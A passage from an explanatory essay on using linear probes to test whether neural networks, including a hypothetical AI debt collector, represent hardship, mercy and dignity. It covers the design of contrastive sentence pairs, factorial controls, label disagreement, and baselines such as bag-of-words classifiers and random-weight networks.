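The researchers then edited the agent's plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of these levels, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. In levels where the agent had to push a box the long way round, the edit worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. The agent therefore encoded plans and used them to earn reward, although the reward was not defined in terms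 of plans. During training, the probes became more accurate as extra time before the first move began to help the agent solve more levels.

Earlier work had found human concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, took positions from 100,000 recorded games and scored each one for many chess concepts, ranging from whether a player still has both bishops to the overall evaluation by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. They trained linear probes at every layer and at many points in training, and compared them with probes trained on the raw board and probes trained to predict random numbers. Many concepts began to be readable at around 32,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards a probe after ten layers explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's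 evaluation. The board already contains all the information, so the network's contribution is to put it into a form that a linear probe can read.

A few concepts had probe scores near zero throughout. Threats and material imbalance were most readable in an early layer and then faded, so a tester who probed only the last layer could have missed them. A low score here is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the probes could use only a few activations and probably handled concepts spread over many squares badly. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a high score might reflect something that merely accompanies the concept. Reward can also produce concepts that people don't have, which a tester working only from a list of human concepts would not look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that are missing from human games. Four top grandmasters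 studied positions that illustrate the new concepts.

### Useful facts that agents failed to learn

Training by reward may not teach an agent to track a value, even when tracking it would be useful. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. In one task, called parity, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent picks about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the machine ends in an accepting state. Allchin knew the state at every step, so a probe could test whether the agent had learned to track it.

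On parity, an agent trained with a weak algorithm earned 66% of the best achievable score, about the same as random play (67%), and the probe beat guessing by one percentage point. Under the same reward scheme, a stronger algorithm raised the score to 79% and the probe's margin over guessing to 13 points. The network had enough capacity to represent the state, since it learned to report the state almost perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers.

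Allchin then generated 153 new automata and trained five agents on each with the stronger algorithm. In 103 of these automata, as in parity, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. Old symbols therefore never stop mattering, and the agent has to track the whole sequence. The probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing on 86 of these 103 automata and on 20 of the other 50. Across these 106 failures, the median score was 48% of the optimum, and only two reached 85%. Agents rarely did well without learning the state, but they often failed to learn it when it would have helped them.

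Allchin also edited the activations along the direction that encoded the state. In seven policies trained with an extra prediction task, the edit switched the agent to the action appropriate for the new state in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for a random direction of the same size. In five agents trained on reward alone and rewarded when the sequence ended in 101, the edit succeeded in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for a random direction, and two of the five did no better than random. So even when a state can be read from the activations of an agent trained by reward alone, it may have little effect on what the agent does.

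The lender's files are probably easier to learn than parity. Allchin extracted automata from seven real process logs, including loan applications and traffic fines, and all of them were learnable. Facts are also easier to learn when they are stated openly. In a harder counting task, Allchin added a signal that revealed the state 10% of the time. The score rose from 72% to 90% of the optimum, and the probe's lead over guessing rose from 24 points to 38.

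### What to expect for hardship, dignity and mercy

The collector built from scratch receives the job loss as an input, so a hardship probe should succeed even if the reward gives the network no use for hardship. The probe might even succeed on an untrained copy with random weights. To learn how the reward affects the network, the tester has to compare the trained network with that copy and with the raw file. If training makes the job loss easier to read, this is probably because job loss predicts payment or accompanies something that does. The debtor with savings and the gambler can help the tester distinguish these explanations from a concept of hardship.

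The network is less likely to represent mercy. To do so, it would have to distinguish a late fee that the debtor owes from one that the lender charged by mistake. If both kinds of fee bring in the same money and lead to the same later payments, the two cases are bisimilar, and the network can merge them without losing reward. If the file records the difference, the network may still encode it, as Ravichander and colleagues' networks encoded tense, but only because it was present in the input.

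The network does not even have leftover information about dignity, because nothing in the file describes how a letter treats its reader and the stock letters are just numbered options to it. Experiments with Sokoban agents and AlphaZero show that an agent can develop concepts people would recognise without learning from human examples, but those concepts helped it solve levels or win games. None of these experiments looked for a moral concept in an agent trained by reward alone, so they neither show that one can arise nor rule it out. If a probe separated humiliating letters from courteous ones in this collector, the tester should first check whether payments explain the result, since some debtors may pay more when a letter shames them and the network may have learned which ones.

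## Building test cases for dignity, mercy and hardship

A collector built on a language model takes prose as input, so a tester can show it sentences with and without a concept and train a probe to separate them. The probe will use any difference between the two groups. If the sentences about mercy also contain more kind words or more innocent people, the probe can score well without detecting mercy. The tester therefore needs to define the concept first, then write pairs of sentences that differ in it but match in whatever usually accompanies it.

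Researchers have looked for care, empathy and forgiveness inside language models, but there appears to be no published probe of dignity itself, so there is little earlier work to copy when building test cases for it.

### Hardship without a sad tone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* separates justifications from excuses. Justifying an act means showing that it wasn't wrong, while excusing it means accepting that it was wrong but denying that the person was to blame, for example because she had no choice. A mitigating circumstance may excuse someone in part. Someone who never owed the money needs no excuse, while someone who stopped paying because her employer closed missed the payments but deserves less blame. For the debt collector, hardship can then mean a circumstance that makes it harder for people to pay and that they didn't cause.

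An obvious pair would be "the factory laid her off" and "the factory promoted her". It is a bad pair, because one sentence is sad and the other is happy, and a probe could separate them by sentiment alone. These pairs are better:

| Hardship | No hardship | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The flood destroyed the shop she owned. | The flood destroyed the shop she had sold. | The disaster and the sad tone |
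| She is delighted with her new baby and is on unpaid leave. | She is delighted with her new baby and is on paid leave. | The happy tone |
| He lost a month's wages when his employer went bankrupt. | He lost a month's wages when his horse came last. | The amount of money lost |

A probe that detects only sentiment should do little better than guessing on the first two pairs. The labels for the third pair depend on the part of the definition about blame. A tester who thinks need alone counts as hardship would label both sentences as hardship and use the pair as a control.

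### Mercy towards someone who is guilty

In *Mercy*, Perry lists three conditions for mercy on which philosophers agree. The agent can choose between a harsh act and a lenient one, the agent chooses the lenient one, and the choice is in some sense unconstrained, so the agent could have been harsh. The lenient act is the one that leaves the recipient less harmed, which may not be the lighter penalty. In Perry's example, pardoning a jailed mafia informer would not be merciful because his former associates would kill him on his release.

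Philosophers disagree about what "unconstrained" means. On the best-known account, from Jeffrie Murphy, a merciful person waives a right in justice to be harsh, as in the example of the late fee. Perry objects that a pirate who spares a captive can be merciful, even though the pirate never had a right to kill the captive. Philosophers also disagree about motive. Markosian (2013), in *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, requires the agent to act out of compassion for the recipient, while Perry requires only that the agent intend to benefit the recipient and overcome a motive to be harsh.

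Murphy's account suits the debt collector best, and it shows what the pairs must hold fixed. If the tester contrasts "the judge freed the man" with "the judge jailed the man", the probe may learn innocence, because judges usually free people they find innocent. Both sentences in a pair should therefore establish the same guilt or the same debt, and only the response should vary:

| Mercy | No mercy | What stays the same |
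|---|---|---|
| The cashier admitted stealing $50, and the owner let him stay. | The cashier admitted stealing $50, and the owner made him leave. | The guilt |
| The tenant broke the window, and the landlord paid the bill. | The tenant broke the window, and the landlord sent the bill. | The damage and who caused it |
| The lender waived the late fee to give her some relief. | The lender waived the late fee to win her next loan. | The leniency |

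The third pair varies the motive, since a lender that waives fees only when it is profitable isn't merciful on either Markosian's or Perry's account. The pirate case is useful as a later test. If a probe trained on cases about guilty people also responds when the pirate spares a captive, it has probably learned more than "a guilty person gets off lightly".

The tester should also keep mercy separate from forgiveness. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* notes that mercy is always overt, while someone can forgive privately. Mercy usually requires authority over the recipient, and the person who shows it needn't be the victim. For example, a boss can let an employee off with a reprimand for an offensive joke that didn't offend the boss. So the labels should depend on what the landlord does about the bill, whether or not he still resents the tenant. Collecting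 sentences that contain the word "forgive" would mix the two concepts and bring in forgiven debts, which philosophers treat separately from forgiven wrongs.

### Dignity with the same material outcome

A word search would work even worse for dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* describes four broad meanings: composure or poise, living up to standards of conduct, high social rank, and the unearned worth that all people share. "He bore the insult with dignity" uses the first meaning, and "the work was beneath his dignity" probably uses the third. Only the fourth is relevant to how a collector should treat every debtor.

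The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about people, such as their being human, when deciding how to act towards them. A letter that praises a debtor's careful budgeting expresses appraisal respect, so contrasting praise with insults would test the wrong kind of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Etinson to study dignity through the ways people violate it. This approach suits test cases because describing a humiliating act is easier than defining human worth.

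Humiliation often comes with a material loss, such as worse terms or a refused application. If the pairs include that loss, the probe can learn who got the money. In these pairs, the person ends up with the same thing either way:

| Respectful | Humiliating | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk made her sign for the food parcel. | The clerk made her sing for the food parcel. | She gets the parcel |
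| The guard searched him behind a screen and let him go. | The guard searched him before a crowd and let him go. | He goes free |
| The nurse asked the old man which soup he wanted and brought it. | The nurse asked the old man's son which soup he wanted and brought it. | He gets his soup |

The set needs this variety. If every humiliating sentence described something done in public, the probe could simply learn publicity.

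Politeness is a harder problem, because respectful people are usually polite. The tester can separate the two by including polite humiliations ("Would you kindly explain to your colleagues why you cannot pay?") and blunt but respectful messages ("You owe $400. Ring me if you can't pay it."). Politeness no longer predicts the label if half the sentences with each label are polite.

### What the words alone give away

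Even a carefully written pair usually differs in some word, and the probe may be able to tell the sentences apart by that word alone. In the food parcel pair, "sing" appears only in the humiliating sentence. To check for this, the tester trains a bag-of-words classifier, which receives the words in each sentence and how often they occur, but not their order. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

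Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built two datasets for *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*. The first has 240 pairs in which one morally loaded word replaces a neutral one, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.86 on it. In the second, "compositional" dataset, a reader has to combine several words to reach the moral judgement. Its 200 pairs, 50 for each of four constructions, keep the main action and change one or two milder words.

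| Construction | Example | Bag-of-words accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Lying to parents to protect or humiliate a brother | 0.64 |
| Target | Giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry or wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | Keeping a secret to keep a sister safe or hurt | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | A judge accepting a gift to free an innocent or guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

Every pair had to pass five automatic checks. The two sentences each have 8 to 20 words and differ in length by at most two words. They share at least 60% of their content words. Neither contains any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" or "torture". No sentence appears twice. The overlap rule was the hardest to satisfy because changing the context tends to require several new words. Reblitz-Richardson needed about five rounds of rewriting.

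The bag-of-words classifier scored 0.63 across all four constructions. The split between training and test data kept both sentences of a pair together, so that their shared wording couldn't leak from one side to the other. The score is above 0.5 because the swapped word is by design a clue, even if a mild one. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added a harder test, training on three constructions and testing on the fourth, which shares almost none of their swapped words. Probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, averaged 0.848, ranging from 0.80 to 0.91 depending on the construction left out, while the bag-of-words classifier fell to 0.598. Even a base model therefore carries information about these moral contrasts beyond the identity of particular words, and it acquires that information early in pre-training.

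This is good evidence, but a bag of words is a weak baseline. It treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, while a language model's activations for the two words are probably similar. A probe could have learned from "humiliate" that unpleasant words signal immoral sentences and applied that rule to "hurt". That can't be the whole explanation, because the hungry stranger and a "shivering child" appear in moral sentences, and the probe still reached at least 0.80 on every construction. Some of the immoral sentences are also odd English, such as the one about keeping a secret "to keep his sister hurt", and a probe might detect the oddness. The tester can check for this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the moral and immoral sentences.

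A stricter kind of pair uses exactly the same words in a different order:

| Concept | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardship | Ana lost her job and Maria kept hers. Ana owes the money. | Maria lost her job and Ana kept hers. Ana owes the money. |
| Mercy | The fee was correct. She could have charged it but waived it. | The fee was correct. She could have waived it but charged it. |
| Dignity | He discussed the weather with her colleagues and the debt with her. | He discussed the debt with her colleagues and the weather with her. |

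A bag-of-words classifier must give both sentences the same answer, so it scores exactly 50%. So does a classifier that averages a fixed vector for each word, which means that detecting unpleasant words doesn't help. A classifier could still use word order, since "waived it" always comes last in the merciful version. Adding reversed versions ("She waived it but could have charged it") removes that clue.

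### Crossing two factors

Some properties vary too much to hold fixed in every pair. A factorial design lets them vary but includes every combination equally often. Suppose that an activation h is a sum of two effects,

h = a·u + b·w + noise,

where a is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, b does the same for a second property, and u and w are their directions. The average difference between the sentences with the concept and those without it is

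u + (p₁ − p₀)·w,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of sentences in each group that have the second property. If 80% of the merciful sentences are polite but only 30% of the strict ones, the "mercy" direction contains half of the politeness direction. If the shares are equal, politeness drops out.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) used this design to separate a moral question's framing from the verdict it calls for. Some questions cite a social rule and ask whether an action is acceptable, and others ask the model to consider the outcomes. Half of the actions in each group are acceptable and half are not, which gives four combinations with 180 training examples each. In a Qwen model, the direction for framing had a correlation of 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict, while the direction for the verdict had a correlation of 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. Llama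 and Mistral models gave similar results.

The design separated framing from verdict, but it couldn't remove clues that came with the framing. On test questions built from the same templates, the probe and a bag-of-words classifier were both always right. Shi then wrote 32 new questions by hand. The probe got 19 of them right, when guessing would get 16, and a simple search for telltale keywords got 24. The scenarios also came from several existing collections, and Shi balanced the framings across the whole dataset but not within each collection. The collection was therefore a partial clue to the framing, like politeness in the example above. When Shi left out one collection in which both kinds of question open with the same words, a probe trained on the others scored 0.517 on it. Shi concludes, with suitable modesty, that the models are sensitive to how someone frames a moral question, which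 may not mean that they have internalised a style of moral reasoning.

For mercy, the two factors are whether the debtor owes the fee and whether the collector waives it. Crossing these factors shows a problem that would be missed with separate pairs. The last three columns show how strongly three hypothetical signals in the network would respond to each case.

| Fee | Collector's choice | Description | Owed plus waived | Fee doesn't match debt | Mercy |
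|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed | Waives it | Mercy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Owed | Charges it | Strictness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charged in error | Waives it | Correction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Charged in error | Charges it | Injustice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The "owed plus waived" signal adds one point for each fact. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 would pick out every case of mercy even if the network had never combined the two facts, so perfect accuracy on mercy doesn't show that the network has a concept of mercy.

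To check for this, the tester averages the activations for each of the four cases and computes

(mercy − strictness) − (correction − injustice).

For the simple sum, the result is (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. For a mercy signal, it is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A result well away from zero shows that the network responds to the combination of the two facts. It could still come from the mismatch signal, which gives (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2 and would be just as strong when someone pays a fee they didn't owe. The tester can distinguish the two by checking these cases of injustice, where a mercy signal should stay low.

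### Which list of values to use

Analysing each word separately is slow, so a tester could use an existing list of values instead. Moral foundations are a popular choice. Yu and colleagues used them to compare a model's internal concepts with people's moral perceptions, which would be difficult with a list that nobody else had used. Reblitz-Richardson drew 40 of the single-word pairs from each of six foundations, but only to balance coverage, not because language models were assumed to organise morality the same way. Schwartz's ten basic values also have the advantage of extensive research on people.

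Neither scheme has a category for dignity, mercy or hardship. A humiliating letter might belong under care, fairness or sanctity, whose opposite is degradation. Mercy looks like care, but it can conflict with fairness to people who paid their fees. A tester who trained a probe on "care" and reported a finding about mercy would be overclaiming. The established schemes are more useful as controls. If a care probe separates the mercy pairs as well as the mercy probe does, the tester has no evidence that the model represents anything more specific than care.

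Researchers can also compile their own list of values. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) drew on existing taxonomies to choose ten, including patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 relevant sentences and 400 irrelevant ones, explained each sentence in abstract terms, and scored every token of the explanations for relevance. In all six models tested, probes trained on these explanations also responded to stories about concrete events, including stories that never name the value. Training on abstract explanations and testing on concrete events is a demanding check, and it would work well for mercy. Contrasting relevant with irrelevant sentences would not work for dignity, though, because a degrading letter is just as relevant to dignity as a respectful one. The probe would learn to detect the topic, but not whether someone was treated with dignity.

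### Who decides the labels

In that study, GPT-4o wrote much of the material and supplied the labels, and the researchers checked the probes against ratings from three other language models. Agreement among models doesn't show that people would agree. A single model's answers can also contradict each other. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models about the same moral scenario in different ways while keeping to one ethical theory. Up to 78% of the comparisons between answers contained a contradiction, depending on the theory and the scenario.

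Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. Markosian reports that philosophers disagree about examples of mercy far more than they usually disagree about examples, and that some call a case a paradigm of mercy while others call it a clear case of something else. He treats it as uncontroversial that a judge shows mercy by giving a thief five years, out of compassion, when the law allows five to ten. Perry argues that a judge who chooses a lenient sentence because it is just is only doing the job, not showing mercy. The two judges have different motives, but a labeller can't tell them apart from the sentence "the judge gave her the minimum sentence". Reblitz-Richardson's labels are also disputable. The judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner is labelled moral, but plenty of people would call the gift a bribe.

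Disagreement between raters limits how well a probe can score by tracking their shared judgement. Suppose each rater departs from that judgement, independently, on 10% of pairs. Two raters then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, and a probe that tracked the shared judgement perfectly would score about 90% against either rater's labels. If a probe scored 98% against one rater's labels, the tester should suspect that it had detected a clue in the wording or a habit of that rater.

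Some disagreements come from culture. Nokhiz and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment, which found that responses to moral dilemmas differ systematically between cultures. Judgments about dignity are especially likely to vary, because societies differ in what they consider degrading. In some families, asking the son about his father's soup would be ordinary courtesy. Theories of dignity also differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* notes that the concept sometimes supports strict prohibitions and sometimes empowers the individual. If the woman at the food bank offers to sing for her parcel, this might be acceptable under one theory but objectionable under another, even though she volunteered.

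It is better to recruit raters from several communities, have them label every pair without seeing the intended answer, and keep their individual labels, since a majority vote would hide their disagreements. The tester can then train the probe on pairs that nearly everyone labels the same way and report its results on the disputed pairs separately for each community. If the probe matches one community's labels on those pairs, the model may encode that community's idea of dignity, and the tester should describe the finding that way.

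## Training a probe and ruling out cheap explanations

Once the tester has labelled pairs, they can fit a probe quickly, and it will often score well, but finding out why it scores well takes most of the work.

### From sentences to scores

The tester first decides which token to read. In a model that writes from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The lender waived the late fee to give her some relief", the activation at "waived" comes too early to reflect the motive. Jisun read the last token before the model's reply, a natural place to look for information that could affect it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, averaged the activations over all tokens instead. Averaging suits short sentences, but in a 2,000-token case file, a ten-token mention of a job loss makes up only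 half a percent of the average, though later tokens may carry the information too.

The best layer varies between models, so the tester records activations at every layer. BACH-V, Zhang and colleagues' study of ten values, used layer 25 of 36 in one Qwen model and layer 8 of 42 in a Gemma model. The tester then divides the sentence pairs into three sets, one for fitting the probes, one for choosing a layer, and one for the final test. Both sentences of a pair go in the same set.

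The simplest probe is a difference of means. If h̄₁ is the average activation of the texts with the concept and h̄₀ the average of those without it, the direction is

m = h̄₁ − h̄₀,

and a new text with activation h gets the score m · h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Logistic regression instead learns a weight vector w and an offset b that turn each activation hᵢ into a probability,

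pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hᵢ + b))).

It chooses them to minimise

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups. Logistic regression can give little weight to a difference that is too noisy to help. For the moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of about 0.7 between the two kinds of direction, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular.

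Suppose three hardship texts score 5, 4 and 2, and three texts without hardship score 3, 1 and 0. Three measures describe how well the scores separate them:

- Accuracy is the share of texts on the correct side of a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, it is 4/6, or 67%.
- AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it. Hardship wins 8 of the 9 possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.89.
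- Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Here it is (3.67 − 1.33)/1.53, or about 1.5.

A probe's accuracy can collapse on a new kind of text even when it still ranks examples well. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on plain statements and applied them to short stories about dilemmas. The authority and loyalty probes classified the stories little better than chance. Yet for every moral foundation, the probe scored the moral story above its neutral counterpart more than 95% of the time. Moving to stories had shifted all the scores, so the threshold learned from plain statements was in the wrong place. A tester who moves from invented sentences to real case files should report AUROC, which measures ranking without a threshold, alongside accuracy.

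### Why training accuracy means nothing, and test accuracy may mean little

Reblitz-Richardson had 32 training pairs for each foundation, which makes 64 texts, and each activation had 2,048 numbers. To fit the labels perfectly, a linear probe only has to solve 64 equations of the form

w · hᵢ + b = +1 or −1.

Fitting a linear probe to 64 labelled texts means solving 64 equations with 2,049 unknowns (2,048 weights and the offset). Unless the activations happen to line up in some special way, a solution exists for every possible set of labels. Similarly, in two dimensions, a straight line can separate any one of three points from the other two, as long as the three aren't all on one line. A probe could therefore reach 100% training accuracy even if the tester labelled the texts by flipping a coin.

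Held-out texts avoid this problem, but small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a probe gets 15 of 16 right, or 94%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion p̂ out of n cases, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a probe classifies 15 of 16 texts correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 72% to 99%. Even 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%, as Reblitz-Richardson notes. With 150 correct out of 160, the interval narrows to between 89% and 97%. These calculations treat the texts as independent, but the two sentences of a pair are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

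Choosing the best layer by its test score makes the result look better than it is. A probe that performs at chance has about a 4% chance of getting at least 12 of 16 texts right. If the tester tried such a probe on each of 16 layers and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 12 is nearly 50% (1 − 0.96¹⁶). The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but the tester should still choose the layer on the second set of pairs and report the score on the third.

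A small training set also makes the direction uncertain. To measure this, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time and compared the new direction with the original. A direction counted as stable if its average cosine similarity to the original was above 0.8. In a 16-layer model, nearly all the directions in the last ten layers were stable, but most of those in the first six were not, even though the probes there were almost always right.

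### The probe may have learned the labels by itself

A probe can memorise labels that have nothing to do with how the network organises its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. ELMo couldn't have encoded these random tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

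| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the real task and far more on the random one, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because a probe can identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

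*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Arbitrary labels take more bits, so this measure penalises memorisation without a separate control task.

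The tester's labels belong to whole sentences, so the easiest control is to shuffle them. A complete shuffle breaks the link between the labels and every clue, but a restricted shuffle can preserve the link to a clue the tester already suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. Early states did so more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

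For the debt collector, the clue might be the type of debt. Suppose 70% of the medical files involve hardship, compared with 30% of the car loans, and there are equally many of each. A probe that detects only the type of debt will score 70%. If the tester shuffles labels within each type, the same probe will still score about 70%, so its selectivity will be zero. A complete shuffle would reduce the control score to 50% and make the probe look selective.

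*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a probe with hidden units to look for a model's answers in its early layers, and a control task showed that six apparent successes were shortcuts based on the labels. High selectivity makes memorisation unlikely, but a probe that detects sad words would also be selective, because sad words are correlated with hardship and not with shuffled labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

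### An untrained network may do as well

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual statistical analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and proposes comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights. If B random copies go through the same analysis, the p-value is

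p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies matched the collector's hardship probe, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained network.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for positive and negative sentiment did better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. The randomized copies still carried information about which words were in a sentence, so a probe could learn which words appear in positive reviews.

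*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network trained by reward to build molecules, which makes it a close parallel to the collector built from scratch. A linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained network. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate high-reward molecules that chemists could make, but the probes weren't sensitive to what it had learned.

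Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes passed this check. On OLMo-2 1B before any training, their average accuracy was 0.51, about chance. However, with only 64 training texts, few words appear often enough for a probe to learn them from scrambled activations. This probably made the check easier to pass than it would have been with the film reviews.

Comparing a trained model with a fully randomised one also doesn't show whether the trained layers contribute to a probe's success, because a trained model's word vectors contain a lot of information before any layer processes them. In another experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained word vectors of a small model called Pythia and randomised only the layers above them. Probes predicting the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variance from the word vectors alone and 38% after the last random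 layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. For hardship, the tester should randomise the whole network in one test and only the layers in another. If random layers on top of trained word vectors do as well as the full collector, hardship is still encoded, but the trained layers have added nothing to what a probe can get from the individual words.

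### Vocabulary and register

The previous section's bag-of-words baseline measures how far individual words give the label away. Texts can also differ in register, meaning how formal or conversational they are, or in general topic. Jisun controlled for these with residualisation, which removes the part of the probe's score that the surface of the text can predict:

1. A separate, smaller model turns each text into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it.
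2. A classifier learns to predict the label from the embedding. Its output for held-out texts is the surface score t.
3. A regression predicts the probe's score s from the surface score, s = a + bt + r.
4. The tester calculates Cohen's d from the leftover part r.

Suppose hardship texts have an average probe score of 3 and other texts have 1. Their average surface scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and b is 2.5. The difference in surface scores then accounts for 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.5 points of the 2-point gap in probe scores, leaving 0.5.

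Both of Jisun's empathy directions remained detectable in all three models after residualising, though the result for resonance in Llama was the weakest and varied most with how the data were split. Residualising also changed the choice of layer. In Llama, the resonance direction was strongest at layer 10 before it and at layer 5 after.

This control can remove too little or too much. It reduces the whole text to one number, so any surface clue that the number doesn't capture stays in r. Sentence embeddings capture meaning as well as style. If they encode hardship, the surface score will too, and subtracting it will remove some of what the tester was looking for. A gap that survives is therefore useful evidence against a surface explanation, but one that disappears could have come from surface features or from hardship. The correction applies only to the probe's scores, and Jisun steered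 with the original directions, which could still contain surface features.

### General goodness

A mercy probe could pass all these checks by detecting only that something good happened. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (*Value Entanglement*, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of how moral the actions were and how grammatical the sentences were had almost no correlation (r = 0.05).

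Many models confused morality with grammar. In a small Qwen model, moral and grammatical ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 and a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29, although neither has errors. Grammar barely affected the model's moral ratings, which closely followed people's (r = 0.97).

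Cho and colleagues found the same pattern inside the model. They built a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and a grammatical direction from correct and incorrect sentences. They then scored the test sentences along both directions, and the correlation between the two scores reached 0.75 in one layer. One possible explanation is that immoral acts and bad grammar are both rare in text, so the model might respond to anything unusual. But the ratings still had a correlation of 0.40 when the researchers used sentences that were equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar.

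Price ratings showed a similar effect in another version of the test, where each sentence mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. The Qwen model's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only about 0.3 with actual prices. Reversing the moral component of the activations raised the correlation with actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55 and also improved grammar ratings, so moral information had been interfering with both judgements. Larger closed models mostly separated morality from grammar, but some smaller closed models still mixed morality with price.

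The study also shows why the choice of controls matters. Cho and colleagues had confirmed that their directions did not predict unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals or the temperature of US states. Only the comparison with other kinds of goodness revealed the problem. A tester who checks a mercy probe only against sentences about tense or weather would therefore miss the most likely confusion. Better controls would be pairs where something good happens without mercy, such as a debtor winning the money she owes, and pairs where the debtor's letter is either well written or full of mistakes.

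### Six moral directions and what they share

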